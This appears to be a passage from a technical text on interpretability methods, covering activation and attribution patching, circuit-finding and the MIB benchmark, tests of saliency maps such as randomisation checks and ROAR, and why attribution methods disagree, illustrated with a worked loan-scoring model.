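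When there is no suitable changed prompt, researchers corrupt the input directly. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they can add random noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" and then restore the activations of a few layers at a time. Li and Janson instead replaced those tokens with an optimal constant, which showed more clearly which layers mattered. Restoring the most important group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, up from 20.2% with noise, while restoring a stretch of unimportant layers recovered 1.7%, down from 7.0%.

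### Backup components

Patching one component at a time can miss components that have a backup. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, 3 and 2, and both would be 0 on the changed prompt. Patching the first lowers the output by 1, patching the second has no effect, and patching both lowers it by 3. Similarly, when the bank retrained its model without income, the model used rent instead, but here the backup takes over without retraining.

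GPT-2 small has backups of this kind for IOI. Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and others become active when an analyst disables the name movers. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found in *Slaying the Hydra* that ordinary patching gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When they held some later components at their original activations to stop them compensating, the name movers' score rose to 1.16 and the backups' score fell to 0.60.

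Holding components fixed did not always help. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues fixed every eligible component in their circuit-finding method, all their evaluation scores fell on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The analyst also has to decide what to measure. Ordinary patching correctly shows that the model can largely do without the main heads, while the adjusted score shows how much those heads contribute when nothing replaces them.

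### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component and prompt, or about 32,500 runs per prompt to test every connection in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. If h is a component's activation on the original prompt x and h′ is its activation on the changed prompt, a first-order approximation gives

f(x with h replaced by h′) − f(x) ≈ (h′ − h) · ∇ₕf(x).

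The term ∇ₕf(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The formula applies the idea of gradient times input to components. Two forward passes provide h and h′ for every component, and one backward pass provides all the gradients. The formula can also score a connection if the analyst takes the gradient at the receiving component's input.

Attribution patching gives an exact estimate if the output is linear in the activation, as the loan score is. The probability is nonlinear, so the estimate has the same errors as the gradient on income. For the applicant with the very low income, moving the income component to its average gives an estimated rise of almost zero, but the true rise is 0.62. Taking the gradient from the changed record instead gives an estimated rise of 1.88, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. Attribution patching is therefore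 least reliable for large swaps and for components whose effect has saturated.

Backup components cause a different error. In the example with activations of 3 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the larger activation and 0 for the smaller one, so the estimated effects are −3 and 0. The true effect of swapping only the larger one is −1, because the smaller one then takes over, which the gradient does not capture. Researchers often reduce the saturation problem by using integrated gradients between the two prompts, but this still gives each component a single score and does not show which components can replace each other.

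### Learning a mask over connections

Analysts can also search for a circuit directly. They give each connection a mask weight m between 0 and 1 and let it pass on

m·h + (1 − m)·h′,

where h is the sending component's current activation and h′ its replacement. With the model frozen, they adjust the weights to minimise a total such as the one in Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), *All Circuits Lead to Rome*:

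(loss of the behaviour) + λ₁ · (expected share of connections kept) + λ₂ · (incompleteness).

The last term penalises a circuit if the connections it leaves out can do the task on their own. If we use mean replacement and only the first two terms in the loan network, removing the income component adds 4 to the squared error and removing the other component adds 1. When the penalty for keeping a component is between 1 and 4, the best circuit therefore contains only the income component.

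Each connection in a circuit must be either kept or removed, but gradient descent can leave many weights between 0 and 1. Most methods therefore add random noise to the weights during training, which pushes them towards 0 or 1. Li and Janson developed a version that sometimes uses intermediate weights to get a useful gradient and otherwise turns connections fully on or off. For IOI, it found a circuit of 385 connections. ACDC, an older method that removes connections one by one if the loss barely rises, needed about twice as many for a similar loss.

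The choice of replacement values matters in language models too. Li and Janson's circuits with 1,000 connections had an 88% lower loss when everything outside the circuit was replaced with optimal constants than when it was replaced with resampled activations. The loss with optimal constants was also 32% lower than with activations from changed prompts.

An ordinary mask gives a circuit of one size, so analysts have to train another mask for each size they want. *Matryoshka attribution* draws a new size at random for every training step and requires the mask weights to add up to that size. Each component's score has to work at every size, so one run produces a ranking of the components. Training a separate mask for each size with two older mask methods took about 50 times as much compute.

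### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) appeared in 2025 to make these methods comparable. Its main track tests how well they find circuits for IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark includes only tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time. A second track tests methods for locating a particular concept in a model's activations.

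MIB replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from a changed prompt and calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)),

where m is the difference between the logits for the two answers. It does this for circuits that contain from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so a higher value means a stronger preference for the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model.

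Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give results on hidden test data. Averaged over the 11 combinations of model and task, they are:

| How the method scores connections | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching with mean activations | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Attribution patching with a changed prompt | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
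| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |

Using a changed prompt instead of the mean roughly doubled the CPR, partly because MIB tests circuits with changed prompts. Integrated gradients over inputs raised the CPR by another two thirds but made little difference to the CMD.

Exact patching beat its approximation, integrated gradients over inputs, in only one of the three combinations of task and model for which it has results. Its CPR was higher on IOI with GPT-2 (2.30 against 1.85) but lower on two tasks with Qwen (1.21 against 1.63 and 0.85 against 1.16). Exact patching measures each connection with all the others intact, whereas MIB tests what remains after most connections have been removed.

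Three teams entered new circuit methods in the 2025 competition. One averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask. This raised the CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2, from 1.63 to 1.88 for IOI on Qwen, and from 1.16 to 1.19 for multiple-choice questions on Qwen. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign across samples of the data. Its method achieved some of the lowest CMDs, but did much worse on multiple-choice questions on Llama, where its CMD was 0.45 and that of integrated gradients was 0.14.

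In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* led the public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6. The next method scored 1.95, and a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score only about 1. The Matryoshka circuits score higher because they prefer the right answer much more strongly than the model does, as expected from a method trained to maximise that preference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method's published circuits for whole components on MIB's public data and found an average CMD of about 0.92. Their own method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of components have the largest effect when patched together, and its CMD was about 0.24.

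The ranking therefore depends on what the analyst wants. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole computation, including the parts that make the answer less likely. Explaining a trained model usually requires CMD. Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits, so a method can score well without finding a good small circuit.

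### Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Several recent experiments found many circuits for the same task, although researchers often write about "the circuit". Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits, penalising connections used in circuits they had already found. Two of their circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every answer right but shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance. Twenty such circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had just 11 connections in common. Even without the penalty, circuits from 20 runs with different random starts shared only 20 connections.

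Some of this variety may arise because the test was easy to pass. Chen and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero, a state the model never encounters in normal use, and counted an answer as right if the model preferred the correct name to the other. A search with this much freedom may find combinations that work only in that state, as adversarial masks do for images. When Chen and colleagues used another mask method and required circuits to match the model's whole range of predictions, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits rose from 6.4% to 34%.

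The few shared connections also account for much of the circuits' accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that a circuit of only three connections, running from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, got 86.7% of IOI answers right. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing all three from the IOI circuits they had already found lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They did find accurate circuits without the three connections after splitting the task by the order of the names, so apparently only a circuit that has to handle both orders needs any of them.

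Makou and colleagues found a shared core in a different task. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the models had to continue with D. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits for tokens of different frequencies. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. These differences may not mean that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways, because connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared retained at least 99% of the performance.

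To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two. They also found that many earlier evaluations were too lenient because the evaluations kept every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, not just the selected ones. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

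Yavuz looked for alternatives within a single group of 12 neurons by testing all 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer had been lower. Explanations based on inputs can be ambiguous in the same way, as when either income or rent alone was enough for a refusal.

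A circuit that is found consistently for one task may also support other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by about as much as removing its own. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent. An engineer who wants to disable one behaviour should therefore check what else the circuit supports. Makou and colleagues recommend that an engineer who wants to understand the behaviour repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most of the circuits.

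## Testing whether an explanation is right

Researchers can rarely compare an explanation with the correct one, because they usually want an explanation when they don't know how the model works. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a paradox. The loan model is an exception because its formula is short enough to read.

A convincing picture is not evidence that an explanation is right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from popular explanation methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in an image without using any model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. If such a map shows the outline of a bird, the outline comes from the photograph and would appear whatever the classifier did, so it doesn't show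 that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape.

Researchers have to test explanations indirectly. It makes sense to start with the quickest test, which can rule out a method before anyone spends weeks retraining networks.

### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

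1. Explain a prediction of the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and explain the same input again.
3. Continue down through the layers until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a second version, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

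A method fails if it gives much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights, because it then can't help anyone find faults in what the network learned. A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. A faulty explanation program that swapped the weights of income and rent in the loan model would pass, because its output would still change with the weights.

The researchers tested classifiers of photographs, digits and clothes. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to make a coarse map. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed, whichever layers the researchers randomised.

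After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the signs of the attributions had changed so much that their rank correlation with the originals was close to zero. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so the structure of the image remains in the map whatever the network's parameters are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, and reported that the conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

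A good method can fail the test. When a digit is the only thing in an image, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and similar maps would then be correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore uses tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, each input contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Plain gradients also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to show which method is better.

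It can also reward a bad method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, examined the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images look. One factor in its formula is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is very low and the method that produced them passes easily. The gradients of many networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

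Binder and colleagues add that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should give the patch a low score both before and after randomisation. In their own occlusion test, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This ranking is roughly the reverse of the one from the randomisation tests.

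Mask-based methods can also pass. The maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised. Given these criticisms, a failure is a good reason to investigate a method further, but neither a pass nor a failure is enough to rank one method above another.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can build the data themselves so that they know which features the model relies on. If a method misses a feature that the model uses, or credits one that it ignores, the method is wrong in that case. Passing this test is reassuring only for faults of a similar kind.

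Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that had no animal in them, so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers compared maps from 15 explanation methods with an ideal map that covered only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but the researchers had built that one partly from each method's own map of the background, which makes agreement easier.

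The methods were worse at revealing other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much the same as maps from a network trained with the right labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The maps would therefore be little help to someone looking for labelling errors.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings with maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were, in that order, 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model; 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds; and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Testers rejected the last model mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They might have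 relied more on the maps in a task such as reading X-rays, where most people can't judge the predictions. The study covered accidental faults, but a model's builder can also deliberately influence what explanations show.

An engineer often doesn't know which fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal to one class of images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes made the model switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

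For the hand X-rays with a tag, maps made with gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67 for similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag. Maps from sound models scored 0.46 to 0.56 on the same images, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

When an X-ray has no tag, its map cannot highlight one. The sound and faulty models' maps of these images did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer has no sound copy of the model to compare with, and the difference would not show what was wrong.

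The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, and told only some of them about possible spurious signals. One of the explanations was TCAV, which measures how much a concept that the user supplies, such as "striped pattern", affects a prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
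|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a tag can test this without a map, by adding the tag to other images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers checked their models this way. A map would be most useful for revealing problems nobody had suspected, and the two studies provide little evidence that it does so.

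In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "explanatory inversion" for explanations that follow the model's output instead of the way it reached that output. To test for this, they planted features that the model had not learned to use. For example, they trained a network to tell circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the corner of every square. In data with six features, they made an irrelevant feature follow the outcome at test time. For a small neural network, the agreement of SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion with the correct attributions fell from 88–91% to 83–87%.

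The paper's main measure, the inversion score, rose much more, from about 27% to 43% for the same network. This score is hard to trust because an explanation does worse on it if a feature's attribution changes in step with the model's output. In the loan model, occlusion gives income an attribution of 2·x1, which is exactly what income adds to the output, so the two always change together. A correct explanation would therefore get the worst possible mark on this part of the measure.

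The design also assumes that the planted feature has no effect on the model. A network trained without bright corner pixels may still react to one, in which case an explanation that highlights it is right. A replication can test this assumption by removing the pixel and checking that the output stays the same.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Planted answers test a method on a model built for the purpose. To test explanations of the model they actually have, analysts often use a deletion curve. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, describe the procedure for tables:

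1. Rank the features of each case by importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with another value and measure the model's performance.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none of the original values remain.
4. Plot performance against the number of features replaced.

A good ranking makes performance fall quickly when the most important features are replaced first. An insertion curve starts from an input with every feature replaced and restores the most important ones first, so a good ranking makes performance rise quickly.

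Suppose the analyst replaces the loan model's features with their averages, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The average squared error is 1 before any replacement. With the correct ranking of income, length of record and rent, the errors after each step are 5, 6 and 6. With a wrong ranking of rent, income and length of record, they are 1, 5 and 6. The average over the three steps is 5.67 for the correct ranking and 4 for the wrong one, so the test favours the correct one.

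A steep fall may reflect the model's response to inputs unlike its training data, so it does not prove that a ranking is good. With the rule that subtracts 10 points when income and rent differ by more than 1.5, setting every rent to the average would raise the error from 1.08 to about 14.4, which would make a ranking with rent at the top look excellent.

Hameed and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters, using one artificial and four real datasets. They replaced features with the median, a random value from the training data, or the value furthest from the original. With the furthest value, performance on the artificial data collapsed within the first 15% of features. They recommend three checks:

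- Train a model on shuffled labels. If the curve falls below this model's performance, strange inputs are probably responsible.
- Add a few random features to the data. Changes in the curve after the point where these features rank mean little.
- Delete the features in random order as well. A useful ranking should do clearly better.

Replacing features with the furthest value produced about three times as much area below the shuffled-label floor as the other replacements did.

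The baseline used within the explanation method also matters. Hameed and colleagues measured the area between each explanation's curve and the curve for random order, where a larger area is better. For explanations of individual cases, the area was 0.037 when the baseline was the five most similar cases, 0.081 for the median, 0.195 for a sample of the training data and 0.229 for a sample from the opposite class. For global rankings, the area ranged only from 0.087 to 0.112.

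Replacing the yes-or-no columns for a person's region one at a time can create someone who lives in two regions or none. Hameed and colleagues add up the scores of such columns and replace the whole group at once with a real category.

Deletion tests are also circular when they judge methods that optimise deletion. Occlusion gives the top rank to the feature whose removal changes the output most, so no other method can beat it on the first step of a deletion curve that uses the same replacement and measures the same output. Optimisation methods have a similar advantage when the test uses the measure they optimise, as in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. Cai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wang and Wang that optimised the deletion score and found removal orders that changed the prediction as much as possible but no longer reflected how the model behaves. Testing masks with a replacement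 that the search did not use, as Fong and Vedaldi did, makes the comparison fairer, and testing against a planted answer avoids the problem altogether.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of information from the effect of strange inputs. Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

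1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy on altered test images.
4. Compare the result with removing random pixels and with removing the pixels that an edge detector selects.

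A lower accuracy indicates a better method. On ImageNet, an ordinary network was 76.68% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers removed a random 90% of the pixels, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random removal on any of the three image collections. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, though it takes more computation. The only methods that clearly beat random removal were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. They were also the only ones to score below 0.1 on the bird and dog backgrounds, perhaps because they concentrate on a few pixels.

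A large fall in accuracy after retraining is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative. A small fall is ambiguous, because other pixels may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and test several levels of removal to detect it. In the loan model, the ambiguity is enough to reverse the verdict:

| Order of removal | Errors with the original model | Average | Errors after retraining | Average |
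|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, length of record, rent | 5, 6, 6 | 5.67 | 1.76, 2.76, 6 | 3.51 |
| Rent, income, length of record | 1, 5, 6 | 4 | 1, 5, 6 | 4 |

After retraining, the ranking that puts rent first does better, although the bank's model ignores rent, because removing rent early prevents a new model from using it in place of income. ROAR thus partly tests whether a ranking finds all the useful information in the data, which an explanation of one model need not do. The new network may also infer the class from the shape of the removed area, as Jethani and colleagues pointed out.

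The test needs a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, a total of 120 training runs. It used the small CIFAR-10 photographs because running the test on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

In November 2025, Cai and colleagues identified another flaw, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores and leaves those with negative scores, which may be highly informative. Suppose a classifier treats whiskers as evidence for cats and against foxes, although both have them. ROAR erases the whiskers from pictures of cats and leaves them in pictures of foxes. A new network can then learn to use whiskers as evidence for foxes and classify the altered images well, so ROAR rates the explanation poorly even though it describes the original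 classifier correctly. The sign issue is consistent with the earlier results, since the scores from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are never negative.

One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so that higher accuracy means a better explanation. They also tried adjusting only the last layer of the original network, using 10% of the training images, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the explained model unchanged.

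The new tests changed the rankings of the explanation methods. Under ROAR, with 90% of the pixels removed, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking of pixels on three small image collections. Of the three methods, integrated gradients came first on one collection and last on another. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, integrated gradients came first on all three collections.

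Cai and colleagues take this as support for their tests because they expected, from theory, that integrated gradients would rank first. That reasoning assumes part of what a test should establish. They also replaced the removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients used, which probably helped that method. Their argument about signs is convincing without the new rankings, but the rankings are weaker evidence that integrated gradients is the best method.

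On SwinT, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, however, integrated gradients did about as well as random selection. Cai and colleagues suggest that saturation may be responsible, or that the effects of different features may cancel along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For example, if f = (x1 − x2)², the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), both features get an attribution of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points along the line restored much of the performance.

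### Tests for counterfactuals

Deletion curves and ROAR need a score for every feature, so they do not apply to a counterfactual, which is another input. Randomising the model is also of little use, because an analyst can test a counterfactual directly by running the model on it.

The most basic test, called validity, is to run the model on the counterfactual and see whether it gives the desired result. If it does, the claim about the model is true. For a search method, the analyst can report the share of cases in which it succeeds.

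The next test is whether a valid counterfactual changes the input more than necessary, as when a language model proposes the largest possible house although a smaller one would do. The analyst can compare the counterfactual's distance from the original input with the shortest distance found by other searches, or with the true minimum if a solver or a complete list of inputs provides it. The comparison is fair only if every method uses the same measure of distance.

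Testing plausibility requires data as well as the model. The nearest counterfactual for the refused applicant raises income to just above −0.25 and leaves rent at −0.9. The typical rent at that income is about −0.22, and the applicant's rent is 1.5 standard deviations below it, which is unusual but not absurd. For the applicant with the very low income, the gap was almost eight standard deviations. With many features, an analyst could instead measure the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real records. A search that stays close to real data often has to move further from the original input, so a method can do well on one of these tests by doing badly on another. All three results therefore belong in a report on a search method.

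## When the methods disagree, and which one to use

Two explanations of the same model can both be correct and still rank its features differently. The table collects results for the loan model. The first two rows cover all applicants, and the others cover the refused applicant.

| Method | Income | Rent | Length of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the feature (rise in squared error) | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
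| Shuffling the feature (rise in squared error) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of the score | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, with the average as baseline | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values with plausible replacements | −1.19 | −0.81 | 0.5 |
| Mask for what carries the refusal | keep | hide | hide |
| Nearest counterfactual, by total change | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining ranks length of record first because no other column contains the same information. Shuffling ranks income first because the existing formula gives it twice the weight. The gradient for income is positive because earning more raises the score, but occlusion gives income a negative value because this applicant earns less than average. Rent gets −0.81 in one row because a low rent suggests a low income, and 0 elsewhere because the formula ignores it. The mask hides length of record because it counted in the applicant's favour, and the counterfactual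 leaves it unchanged because income adds more to the score per unit.

Explanations can disagree for three reasons. They may answer different questions, as in most of these rows. They may use different settings, such as the baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. They may also contain estimation error, as when LIME uses too few random samples. More computation removes only the estimation error, so an analyst can increase the samples first, then give both methods the same output and baseline. Any disagreement that remains is probably because the methods answer different questions.

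### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

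The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k highest-ranked features in two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign instead.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two measures are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, calculated over features the user chooses. For the gradient and occlusion rows above, with k = 2, feature and rank agreement are both 1, but sign agreement is 0.5 because income has opposite signs in the two rows. The rows don't contradict each other, so a low score on these measures doesn't mean either explanation is wrong.

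Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, including COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Of the 15 pairs, 10 had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same image regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

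Estimation error probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilised. The pattern on COMPAS seems to arise more because the methods measure different things. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two methods measure contributions.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had run into disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested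 measuring faithfulness.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky when the aim is to find faults. A doctor who did this might have discarded the explanation that revealed the asthma rule. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but this changes the model, and the methods can still agree on a wrong answer.

### One approximation, many neighbourhoods

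Much of the disagreement has a common mathematical source. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear model g to the trained model f near an input. Each method chooses the g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g)],

where E is an average over altered copies of the input and ℓ measures the mismatch between the two models. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether they match outputs or slopes.

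| Altered copies | Methods |
|---|---|
| The input plus random noise | SmoothGrad; C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features; the plain gradient, as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| Points on the line from zero to the input | Integrated gradients; gradient times input, for points close to the input |
| The input with some features set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the error that even the best linear model must make somewhere. For example, for the applicant with the very low income, the gradient of the probability is accurate for small changes in income but not for large ones. If the model is itself linear, one explanation can be right everywhere, so the theorem sets no limit on accuracy.

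Which method performs best also depends on the test. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicted life expectancy, then altered the features each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, the methods in the last two rows of the table identified unimportant features best. When they added noise, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

For continuous features, they recommend methods that add noise, because these recover the weights of a linear model, while the others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For yes-or-no features, they recommend methods that switch features on and off. The advice for continuous features suits someone who wants to know the model's weights. An applicant who asks what lowered their score needs each feature's contribution instead, which is −2 for a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of −1.

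### What an attribution cannot tell you about a change

People often read a negative attribution as advice to increase the feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be worthless. The theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, and if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each attribution must depend only on that feature's function.

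Suppose we change the loan model so that the part of the score that depends on income falls by 2 for every unit of extra income between −1.25 and −0.75, then rises in a straight line to 0 at the average income. At the applicant's income of −1, it is still −2. With the average applicant as the baseline, the attribution to income is therefore still −2, but a small pay rise would now lower the applicant's score. The attribution doesn't show this change, but the gradient does, because it goes from 2 in the original model to −2.

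The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, with part of the baseline outside the range of changes in question. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise-linear function elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, if a user tries to tell two local behaviours apart from the attributions alone, such as a rising and a falling score, the worst-case chances of recognising each one cannot add up to more than 1, the total a coin toss achieves.

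This result concerns the worst case, and it does not apply to someone who knows that the model is linear. It also doesn't make the −2 wrong as a share of the difference between the applicant and the average. But the failures also occur in ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

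*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes about complex models that a single local explanation is informative only if one can also assume that the model is simple or the explanation stable nearby.

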